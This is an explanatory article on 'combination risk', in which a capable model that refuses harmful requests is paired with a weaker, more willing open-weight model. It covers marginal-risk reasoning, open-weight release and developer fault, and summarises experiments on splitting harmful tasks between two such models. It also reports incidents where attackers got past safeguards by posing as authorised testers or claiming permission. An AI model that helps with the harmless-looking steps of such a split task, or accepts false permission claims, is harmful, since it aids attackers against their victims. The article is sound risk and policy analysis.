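# When a safe open-weight AI model and an unsafe one together enable harm: the risk, the rules and who is at fault

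## What is combination risk?

Combination risk is the added chance of harm when people use several AI models together, beyond what each model enables alone. Ordinary tools show the same pattern. A gardener who wants to take down a high branch needs a ladder to reach it and a saw to cut it. Testing the ladder alone would not show what she could do with both.

In the AI case, a capable model refuses harmful requests and a weaker model does not. Many harmful projects contain some steps that are hard but look harmless and others that are easy but plainly malicious. Someone who can separate the two kinds of step can give the hard ones to the capable model and the malicious ones to the weaker model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found in experiments that such pairs produced harmful results at much higher rates than either model alone.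 The capable model answered harmless questions, as its developer intended, and never produced a malicious output, so the method used no trick to get past its refusals.

In this setting, a model is safe if it does not meaningfully help with a given harm when used on its own. A model is unsafe if it will assist with harmful requests, whether or not it is capable enough to succeed alone. An unsafe model can therefore be fairly harmless in practice, as long as it lacks that capability and nobody combines it with another model.

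Either model may have open weights. A model's weights are the numerical parameters, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers of these models keep the training data and training pipeline to themselves, although the models are often called "open source". The developer of a closed model runs it on servers under its own control, and can watch for abuse, block accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up those powers, because it cannot recall copies that others hold. However, permission to download a model does not guarantee the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the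 processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally at $200,000 or more, while some much smaller models run on a personal computer.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Developers call a release safe because the model refuses harmful requests, lacks the knowledge needed to cause harm, or falls below a capability threshold. A model can meet any of these conditions and still help someone cause harm when they combine it with a second model.

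Refusal is the most familiar safeguard. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, but any dangerous knowledge the model has stays in its weights. Users can train the refusals away if the weights are open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of "uncensored" variants of advanced models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights. Combinations exploit a different gap, which closed models also have. Refusal depends on what a request appears to ask for, so a model can be working as intended when it helps with an innocent-looking step in a harmful task.

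A model that lacks the relevant knowledge offers stronger protection. Developers usually achieve this by filtering hazardous material out of the data before training. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist later attempts to make them harmful far better than models patched after training, and they perform no worse on unrelated tasks. Attempts to make a trained model "unlearn" what it knows have been less successful. Researchers have broken leading methods by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. But filtering limits only what the model knows. The model can still use missing information that a user supplies with the request, and the user might get that information from a second model. Filtering is also designed to leave general skills in programming, analysis and planning intact, so the filtered model is still useful when the unsafe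 model lacks general skill rather than hazardous facts.

Capability thresholds instead treat a model as safe if it is too weak to enable extreme harm, whatever it would agree to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says "enabling capability thresholds" mark abilities that could enable such harm if a developer deployed the model without further safeguards. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend a stricter test, in which developers measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after retraining it and set the threshold lower than they would for a closed model.

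OpenAI ran a test of roughly that kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training them for malicious tasks under controlled conditions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on questions of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, and that other open-weight models did about as well. According to that paper, OpenAI found that the release could add new biological capabilities, while Özcan and colleagues report a finding that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. These findings can both be true if the added capabilities are small.

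Even a thorough test of this sort measures how far one model gets with a harmful task. Tse and colleagues use the term "bottleneck capabilities" for capabilities whose presence or absence most directly determines whether a harm is achievable. A model may be too weak to complete the whole task but able to do the one step at which another model fails, and its score on the whole task would not show this.

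### Complements and substitutes

Measuring how much a pair of models adds to the risk of harm requires comparing four situations: attackers have neither model, only the safe one, only the unsafe one, or both. Even with neither model, there is some chance of harm, because attackers can still use books, search engines and human accomplices.

Two models are complements when they enable more harm together than the sum of what each adds alone. They are substitutes when they can each fill the same role, so that a second adds little once the first is available. For a safe and an unsafe model, the pattern looks like this:

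| World | Chance of harm if the models are complements | Chance of harm if they are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | What it was before | What it was before |
| Safe model only | Barely higher | Barely higher |
| Unsafe model only | Barely higher, because the model lacks skill | Much higher, because the model has the skill itself |
| Both models | Much higher | About the same as with the unsafe model only |

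Combination risk is the part of the increase in the bottom row that neither model accounts for alone. It is nearly the whole increase in the complements column. There is hardly any in the substitutes column, because the attacker already has whatever the safe model could contribute.

Whether two models are complements or substitutes depends on both models and on the task, so it can't be determined from a description of one model. The same pair might be complements for a task that needs difficult programming and substitutes for one that needs only fluent prose. The relation can also change over time, because unsafe models need a capable partner less as they gain skill. Two safe models can each complement the same unsafe model while being substitutes for one another, just as a gardener with a saw can use a ladder but has little use for a second one. This last case causes most of the trouble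 for rules about release, because each safe model's developer can correctly say that withholding its own model would have changed little.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

That defence appeals to marginal risk, which is the difference in risk between a world with the model and a stated comparison world without it, called the baseline. Absolute risk is the total. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines a developer might choose, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, and the company's own previous model. The choice of baseline can determine the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI systems from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which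 one they use. If every developer measures against the others' latest models, each release can appear to add little risk while the total rises to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

Marginal risk is easy to confuse with causation. Something is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Estimates of marginal risk cover everything that might happen after a release, while the but-for test applies to one harm that has already happened. If an attacker succeeds by combining two complementary models and had no replacement for either, both models are but-for causes. If the attacker could have replaced one of them with an equally good substitute, that model fails the test, even though it helped produce the harm.

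The idea of marginal risk addressed a real flaw in early warnings about open models, which often showed that a model could produce something dangerous but not whether people could already get it elsewhere. A policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged readers to judge open models relative to closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University. In February 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, turned this advice into a procedure. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, gives evidence of what open models add, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty.

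They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could still be right, but they could not by themselves show an increase in risk. When they applied the method themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had enabled non-experts to produce them. Both judgements were about the models of early 2024.

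Later that year the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, built its report on open-weight models around the same idea. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with widely available weights than without them, greater than the risk from other technologies and lesser models, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency also warned that marginal analysis does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model merely because equally unsafe systems exist, a warning that later users of the idea have sometimes left out.

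Combinations make it harder to decide how marginal risk analysis should treat the other models in the baseline. The reasoning in 2024 mostly concerned duplication. An open model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little risk, and the more that is already available, the less a new model adds. This holds when the new model is a substitute for what already exists, but the effect reverses when it is a complement. A new safe model can be combined with any sufficiently capable unsafe model already in circulation, so the more of those there are, the riskier its release becomes. Jones and colleagues concluded that even a well-behaved model could carry a large marginal risk.

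Under the NTIA's first condition, harm is not a marginal risk of open weights if the attacker could have sent the innocent steps to a closed model just as easily. The model itself may well add risk, so a finding that opening the weights adds little risk does not show that the model adds little.

### Risk, release and fault

In much of the public argument, people treat three questions as one: whether releasing a model raises the risk of harm, whether it should be released, and whether its developer is at fault if harm follows. A person can consistently answer yes to any of these and no to the others.

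The four worlds frame the question of whether a release raises risk, which has to be answered with evidence. Whether the release should go ahead also depends on what people would lose without it. Kapoor and colleagues said their procedure could not settle release decisions, because it offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and ignores what is lost by withholding a model. Open-weight models can have concrete benefits. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, the guardrails on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigators, who turned to open-weight models instead, as CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

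People on different sides of the argument accept that whether open weights carry risks and whether to release them are separate questions. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), supported by more than 270 organisations, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes prohibition. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* gives a personal estimate of about 100,000 expected deaths a year from the open release of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models have that ability. Its author nonetheless counts faster safety research and greater public awareness in favour of open release. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and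 asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His position does not settle how testers should classify a model whose capabilities become dangerous only in combination with another model's. Some companies' policies further complicate the release decision by allowing weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with fewer safeguards, a practice that GovAI has examined.

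Fault depends on what the developer knew or should have found out, which precautions it took, and how much of the harm depended on the choices of others. Judging developers by risk alone can make a careful one look worse than a careless one. A developer may carelessly release a model without testing it, yet add no risk because an equivalent model is already available. Another may test thoroughly and release a widely beneficial model, yet raise the risk because a partner model it could not have foreseen appears a year later.

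There are few settled norms for assigning responsibility in these cases. Kapoor and colleagues found the division of responsibility between the developer and the user of an open model unclear even when only one model was involved. The essay *Responsibility follows control* traces the difficulty to the number of parties: one organisation trains and releases the model, a repository hosts it, another team retrains it, and a product builder connects it to data, tools and users. Adding an unsafe model brings in a second chain of parties. The two developers may never have dealt with each other, and the person who combines their models may be the only one who knows that both are in use.

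## What happens when a safe and an unsafe model are combined?

Jones and colleagues ran the main experiments on this question in 2024 and published them in 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field. Each experiment paired a capable model with a weaker one that was less likely to refuse requests. The capable models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, all of them closed, while the weaker models all had open weights. The experiments therefore didn't test a safe open-weight model, although the method doesn't require the capable model to be closed.

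### How the experiments define an attacker

Jones and colleagues define misuse by its result. An attacker has a set of models M, and each model m in M turns a prompt x into an output o = m(x). A test r(o) equals 1 if the output is what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, an output passes if it is a working program with a particular security flaw.

At each turn n, the attacker reads the transcript so far, τ, which lists the earlier models, prompts and outputs. She then picks the next prompt, xₙ, and the next model, mₙ, so her strategy is a function a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ). She wins if the new output passes the test and loses after N failed turns.

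Developers examine the case where M contains a single model, or several copies of one, when they test a model by itself. A second model helps only if it is good at something the first is not. Earlier researchers had argued that a single model with strict refusals could help with a harmful task if every piece looked innocent. Adding a second model that refuses less extends this to tasks in which some pieces are openly malicious.

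The researchers point out a loophole in the definition. An attacker who can already write a malicious program could ask a model to repeat it. The output would pass the test even though the model had contributed nothing, and a second model could not improve the result. Comparing one model with two is informative only if the attacker cannot do the work herself.

Jones and colleagues argue that this limit is realistic in two situations. The first is when an attacker wants to automate her work, because she has to choose a strategy beforehand and cannot use her own skill to fix each attempt. The second is if models become more capable than people, because no human attacker will then be able to fill in what the models leave out. The experiments mostly concern automation. The researchers applied one fixed procedure per task to every example, so the scores measure what that procedure achieves. A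 skilled person working by hand might do better, whether she used two models or one.

### Four tasks and two controls

In the flawed-code task, the attacker wants a useful program with a deliberate security hole, the kind someone might slip into shared software to exploit later. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, wrote 100 programming problems and three possible flaws for each, for 300 examples in total. In the image task, the attacker wants convincing nude pictures of adults doing particular things. The researchers used 300 descriptions, split equally among ordinary activities, impossible settings such as lunch in outer space, and yoga on a beach.

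The script task consisted of 130 requests for short hacking programs, such as one that takes control of a remote computer. In the last task, the attacker wanted three tweets, tailored to a particular reader's earlier posts, that would make that reader think worse of a particular politician. A harder version required tweets that would work on two readers at once.

For the code and image tasks, the researchers chose how to divide the work between the two models. The other two tasks have no division that a person would easily spot, so the weaker model proposed one.

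Each pair had to outperform two controls. In the first, a single model attempted the whole task in one request. In the second, a single model worked through the divided task by itself. This second control shows whether the weaker model improved because of the capable model's help or only because the task was split, which can help even a model working alone. DALL-E 3 had only the first control because OpenAI had not enabled the function the second required.

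In the script task, the models failed on their own for different reasons. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet refused at least 96% of the time, while the two weaker models answered about 99% of the time but usually got it wrong.

### What the pairs achieved

The table gives success rates for pairs that include the strongest capable model in each task. Each figure for a model alone is the better of its control scores.

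| Task | Capable model alone | Weaker model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | Llama 2 70B: 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | Mistral 7B: 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | Mixtral 8x7B: 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Images, ordinary activities | DALL-E 3: 0% | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 4% | 14% |
| Images, impossible settings | DALL-E 3: 0% | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | 30% |
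| Images, yoga | DALL-E 3: 1% | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 12% | 54% |
| Hacking scripts | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | Mixtral 8x7B: 10.8% | 21.5% |
| Hacking scripts | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | Mistral 7B: 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Tweets, one reader | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | Mistral 7B: 68.0% | 71.7% |
| Tweets, two readers | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | Mistral 7B: 25.3% | 33.7% |

Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, complement each other most clearly. Their separate scores add up to about 3%, but together they scored almost 43%. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from the French company Mistral, scored higher than Llama 2 70B when combined with Opus, but it also scored higher alone, so Opus added less. Splitting the task cannot explain these gains, because both Mistral 7B and Mistral's larger Mixtral 8x7B did worse when they worked through the divided coding task alone than when they attempted it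 in one go.

The image results follow the same pattern. DALL-E 3 could make a realistic picture that matched its description, which Stable Diffusion often failed to do. The pair's advantage over the better model alone was largest in percentage points for yoga. It was largest in proportion for impossible settings, where the pair succeeded fifteen times as often.

The script scores are lower. Mixtral and Opus together produced 28 working scripts out of 130, twice the 14 that Mixtral produced alone. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the counts are small. They are even smaller for Mistral 7B, which produced three working scripts alone and between five and eight with help, depending on which Claude model helped it.

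The evidence that combining models helps is weakest for the tweets. With one reader to persuade, Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time in a single request and 68.0% of the time when it did the divided task by itself. Adding Opus raised this to 71.7%, a difference within the margin of error, so most of the improvement came from splitting the task. With two readers, Opus helped more, raising the success rate from 25.3% to 33.7%. Jones and colleagues describe these gains from adding Opus as 5% and 33%, which are relative increases, not percentage points. They suggest that combination matters more as tasks get harder, which is plausible, but the comparison between one reader and two is weak evidence for a general rule.

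### Stronger models and small gains

Pairs usually did better when either model was stronger. In the code task, four of the five weaker models had their best results with Opus. But the strength of the weaker model made a much larger difference. When paired with Opus, Llama 2 13B had a success rate of 4.0%, compared with 42.7% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals also affected the results. The smallest Llama 2 model sometimes outperformed the 13B version, apparently because it refused less often.

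Changing the capable partner had little effect by comparison. Llama 2 70B scored 39.0% with Claude 3 Haiku (the least capable of the three Claude models), 39.3% with Sonnet and 42.7% with Opus. An attacker who lost access to Opus could have switched to Haiku and kept about nine-tenths of her success rate. For this task, the Claude models complemented Llama and were close substitutes for one another. The same company made all three and could have withdrawn them together, but separate companies with equally good models could not count on each other to withdraw theirs.

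Mixtral gained least from a capable partner in the code task. It scored 25.3% alone, 24.3% with Haiku, 29.7% with Sonnet and 31.3% with Opus. Even the gain from Opus could be noise, since it is only about 1.6 times its standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. Mixtral still had room to improve, as it failed more than two-thirds of the time even with Opus. It may have been poor at its part of the task, though it clearly benefited from Opus in the script task.

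A model can also play either part. Haiku refused to write hacking scripts less consistently than the other Claude models, so the researchers tried it as the weaker, more willing partner. It produced working scripts 13.1% of the time with help from Opus, and 10.8% when it did the divided task alone. That gain is too small to be strong evidence, but it illustrates that a commercial model with safety training can serve as the unsafe half of a pair if its refusals are inconsistent.

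Jones and colleagues expect misuse of combined models to become more serious as both kinds of model improve. Their results partly support this, since the total success rate rose with the skill of either model. The capable model's share of that success may still shrink as the weaker model improves and needs less help. Combining models should then matter mostly for tasks that are still too hard for the weaker models of the time.

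Models can also differ in ways other than what they refuse. One may have tools or information that the other lacks, or may specialise in a particular kind of work. The researchers suggest that even a model that was good only at explaining things clearly could enable misuse, by simplifying complicated material enough for a weaker model to handle. They did not test such cases, which would be hard to address with refusals because the useful skill is so ordinary.

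### How much weight the results can bear

GPT-4 judged three of the four tasks. The researchers did not include it among the models they tested, in case it rated its own outputs too highly, but they did not have security specialists check its verdicts. The code task alone produced 12,000 outputs, and some of the researchers had trouble assessing the programs without help from a model. A few mistaken verdicts could not turn 3% into 43%, but they could affect the smaller gaps. A judge that overrated polished code would favour the pairs, because the capable model's contribution tends to be polished. The image results don't have this problem, because the researchers rated the images by hand, in shuffled order and without knowing which models had made them.

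Language models wrote most of the tasks. The researchers considered the individual problems well written, though slightly less varied than a set written by people. Opus wrote the coding and hacking problems, so they may have suited its strengths, but Haiku and Sonnet were nearly as useful to Llama 2 70B as Opus was. The tweet experiment was the most artificial. Its "readers" were fake accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation, and GPT-4 guessed how each would react. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone would change their mind about a politician.

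The study also counted an output as a success if it passed a test, which falls short of showing harm. An attacker with a flawed program still has to get other people to install it. The study also had no group of people working without AI, so it covers only three of the four worlds needed to measure combination risk. Leaving out the world with neither model matters little for the attacker the study assumes, who can't do the work herself, but it might matter a great deal for a competent programmer.

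The comparison with single models is open to a larger doubt, because the researchers tried only mild jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). These had limited success, and the researchers suspected that stronger ones would get past the refusals on some of the tasks. Opus's score of 0% therefore means that it resisted a modest attempt. A determined attacker might have got more out of Opus alone, perhaps more than the pair achieved.

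They reply that they held the attacker's skill constant across attacks on one model and on two, and that the attacks on two did better. They also combined the models in deliberately simple ways, so the scores for pairs are also underestimates. This supports the claim that combining models helps an attacker of limited skill, but it doesn't establish whether doing so is the best option for a skilled one. The most durable part of the finding doesn't depend on that comparison. Developers can fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but here the capable model was doing what its developer wanted.

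### Evaluations since 2024

Claude 3 and Llama 2 are now outdated, so the scores are best read as a record of what older models could do together. Both capable and weaker models have improved a great deal since, and how much one can add to the other depends on the gap between them. New measurements would have to use current pairs.

A more recent trial did give people several models at once. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes this trial, a March 2026 collaboration between Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. It compared how novices performed on tasks requiring biosecurity knowledge when they had access to models including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini Deep Research, and when they had only ordinary internet search. This is closer to real use, since an attacker has no reason to use only one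 company's models. But because the trial compared several models with none, it cannot show whether the combination helped more than the best model in it would have alone. Testing that would require additional groups with one model each.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's outputs closed roughly 40% of the capability gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted leading model.

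### Attackers who have used several models

AI companies and security firms regularly publish reports on attackers they have caught. Several reports from 2025 and 2026 describe attackers who used more than one model, but there is little evidence about how they used the models together.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services in "complementary roles". One wrote most of the tools, planned attacks and helped with the day-to-day operation. The attacker turned to the other for more planning help when stuck inside a particular victim's network.

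These roles overlap, because both services planned attacks. AWS does not name the companies or report that either service refused something the other agreed to do. The second service may have supplied a skill that the first lacked, or only a second opinion. The attacker got in through exposed login pages with weak passwords and no second login check, and moved on when a target had better defences. AI let someone with modest skills work on a scale that would once have needed a larger team. It did not get this attacker through the hard technical steps, where pairing with a capable model helped most in the experiments.

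OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a case that resembles half of the experimental method. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for separate pieces of code that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI thinks the developer probably then assembled them into malware elsewhere. A model that was refusing as intended had still supplied useful parts. OpenAI does not say that a second model did the assembly, and a person with the right skills could have done it by hand. OpenAI also found no evidence that ChatGPT had provided anything the developer could not have found in public sources. If it provided nothing more, the marginal risk was low, but OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion and could not see what happened outside its service.

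OpenAI nonetheless reported that attackers were increasingly using several models. A covert influence operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write instructions that seemed to be for a different model that generates video. The operation divided the work by what each product could make, and ChatGPT need not have refused anything. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to help with malware and phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal information), and looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a family of open-weight models from China. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) presents DeepSeek as the model they wanted to use for the automation. OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead, or which model they used if they did.

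OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example.

Hackers used both closed and open-weight models in attacks between May and August 2026. The security firm CrowdStrike found that four hacking groups had relied mostly on versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to a WIRED article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). Their victims included health organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. It's unclear which model was used for which tasks, but the groups got round the models' safeguards, often by presenting the attacks as authorised security testing. Once they could get Claude to help with malicious steps, they had less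 need of another model to carry them out.

Others lied to models in the same way. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes an operation that collected 2,975 working access keys and other credentials in about seven weeks. Its operator built the main tool with two AI coding systems, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misled Codex about the purpose. In an unrelated break-in, Claude stopped when it detected that it was working on a real organisation's system without confirmed permission, but continued after the attacker claimed to have permission.

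A model that falls for a lie is failing at something its developer meant it to do, but the capable model in the experiments did not fail in this way. While lies still work, attackers have little reason to go to the trouble of dividing a task between two models, which may help explain why clear examples of such combinations are so hard to find. Better refusals, though welcome, could therefore push some attackers towards combining models.

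A French-speaking hacker who targeted European political organisations in spring 2026 came somewhat closer to giving models separate jobs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the hacker used Claude to manage a group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents' tasks included vetting findings from different AI models. The hacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic does not name the other models, and it is unclear whether the hacker needed one model to check another's findings or just found it convenient.

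Some attackers simply switch between models, using one as a substitute for another. In 2025 OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had shut down to a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Another group stole keys for several companies' models from an AI vendor, and Anthropic found that the group then ran its attacks with the stolen keys instead of its own. Switching makes it harder for any one company to stop an attacker by closing an account, but it doesn't let the attacker do anything she couldn't have done with the best of those models alone.

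Even the number of models in use can be uncertain. Criminals advertised a service called Xanthorox as an independent, privately run AI for producing malware and phishing messages. Google found that it depended on commercial models, including Google's own Gemini, whose safeguards someone had bypassed (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*). A customer who used Xanthorox alongside Gemini might have believed they were combining an unsafe model with a safe one when they were using the same model twice. Anthropic describes the reverse case, in which a group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model.

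Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes a growing move from simple prompts to software that coordinates many autonomous agents. This means more attackers already have software for dividing up a task, but it doesn't establish that they are combining models, because a single model can run all of the agents in such a system.

Combinations are hard for investigators to detect. An AI company can monitor only its own service, where the harmless part of a divided task looks like ordinary work. If the other model has open weights and runs on the attacker's own computer, no company can monitor the rest of the task. AWS and CrowdStrike identified the use of several models because the attackers had left their own servers publicly accessible. More careful attackers would not have made that mistake, so the shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that combination is rare.

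## What changes when the safe model has open weights?

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the capable model helped by answering questions that looked harmless. An attacker could put the same questions to an open-weight model on her own computer. If that model is equally capable, its answers should help an unsafe model about as much as a closed model's answers do.

When the safe model has open weights, its developer can no longer watch how people use it, close their accounts or withdraw it, which makes every kind of misuse harder to stop. Users can also alter the model, and a user who can remove its refusals may not need to combine it with an unsafe one. The total risk can then be higher even though less of it comes from combining models.

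### Losing control after release

A company that discovers a problem with a closed model can change the model or take it offline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which was getting more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper was written.

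The power to withdraw a safe model matters most when someone releases an unsafe model that complements it after the safe one is already in use. The developer of a closed safe model can retrain it, restrict certain uses or withdraw it. The developer of an open one can stop offering the download, but copies that people already have will keep working. Before releasing the weights, that developer would have to consider complementary models that don't exist yet, which it can't test. It also can't rely on other developers to be careful. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), one company may freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open.

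Losing the ability to monitor use probably matters less when models are combined than in ordinary misuse, because the harmless part of a divided task rarely looks suspicious. Still, in the malware case, OpenAI could see both the malicious requests that ChatGPT refused and the innocent-looking ones. If the model had been open and run privately, its developer would have seen neither.

Many people lack the hardware to run an open-weight model themselves, so they pay a hosting company, which can monitor its customers and ban them. But once the weights are public, nobody can apply such measures to every user, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

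### Refusals that users can remove

If a closed model is safe only because it refuses harmful requests, a user can turn to an unsafe model for the parts it refuses. If the model's weights are open, the user can remove the refusals instead. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of gpt-oss, made for OpenAI's own tests, that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

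Combining a model that no longer refuses with a weaker, more willing one adds little. If refusal is a model's only protection, most of the risk added by opening its weights therefore comes from that model alone. Refusals can still deter casual users, but a developer who calls an open model safe because it refuses is describing the version it released, and users may end up with a modified one.

### Knowledge that a partner could supply

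Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model gives protection that is harder to undo. To find out how much harder, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents on certain biological topics. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

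The filter had two stages. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, and a small language model then judged whether the flagged documents were really a concern. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the program had flagged, which was 8–10% of the documents. The two-stage filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

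The researchers tested the models with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Such questions can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

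Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after the main training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those later safeguards but didn't do the same to the filtered models.

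O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number. Someone able to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands, so they expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training data than computing power. They took their own data from a collection that, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

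But filtering did not stop the models from using information that someone gave them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well with the abstract, but adding circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. No model withstood further training combined with supplied information.

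A partner model could supply the information that the abstract provided in the experiment, but the experiment is a weak guide to how much risk that would add. The researchers wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand, so a correct answer showed little beyond reading comprehension. They also note that a model that repeats information may not help an attacker much if he can look it up himself. The same is true if he can get it by asking the partner model directly. The filtered model adds something only if it can do more with the information than the attacker or the partner could. The experiment was a poor test of that because it used a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

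With a closed model, the ability to use supplied information can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. The developer of an open model cannot control what users supply.

Other attempts at filtering have been less successful. OpenAI gave gpt-oss about half as much biology-related training data as its closed model o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that results depend on how developers filter the data, and developers rarely describe their methods in detail. It's also unclear whether filtering can work where harmful and beneficial skills overlap, as they do in attacking and defending computer systems.

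### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Some models are safe only because they lack skill, which a stronger model could supply, as Claude 3 Opus did for Llama 2 70B in the flawed-code experiment. A developer who tested Llama alone against a capability threshold might have called it safe.

An open-weight model can also become more skilled after release, because anyone with the means can train it further. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss-120b might become with such training. They took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one of similar quality from scratch. Besides removing the model's refusals, they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

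They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The comparison therefore showed roughly whether gpt-oss could become dangerous by OpenAI's own standard. In biology, they also compared gpt-oss with three leading open-weight models to see how much a release would add to what people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

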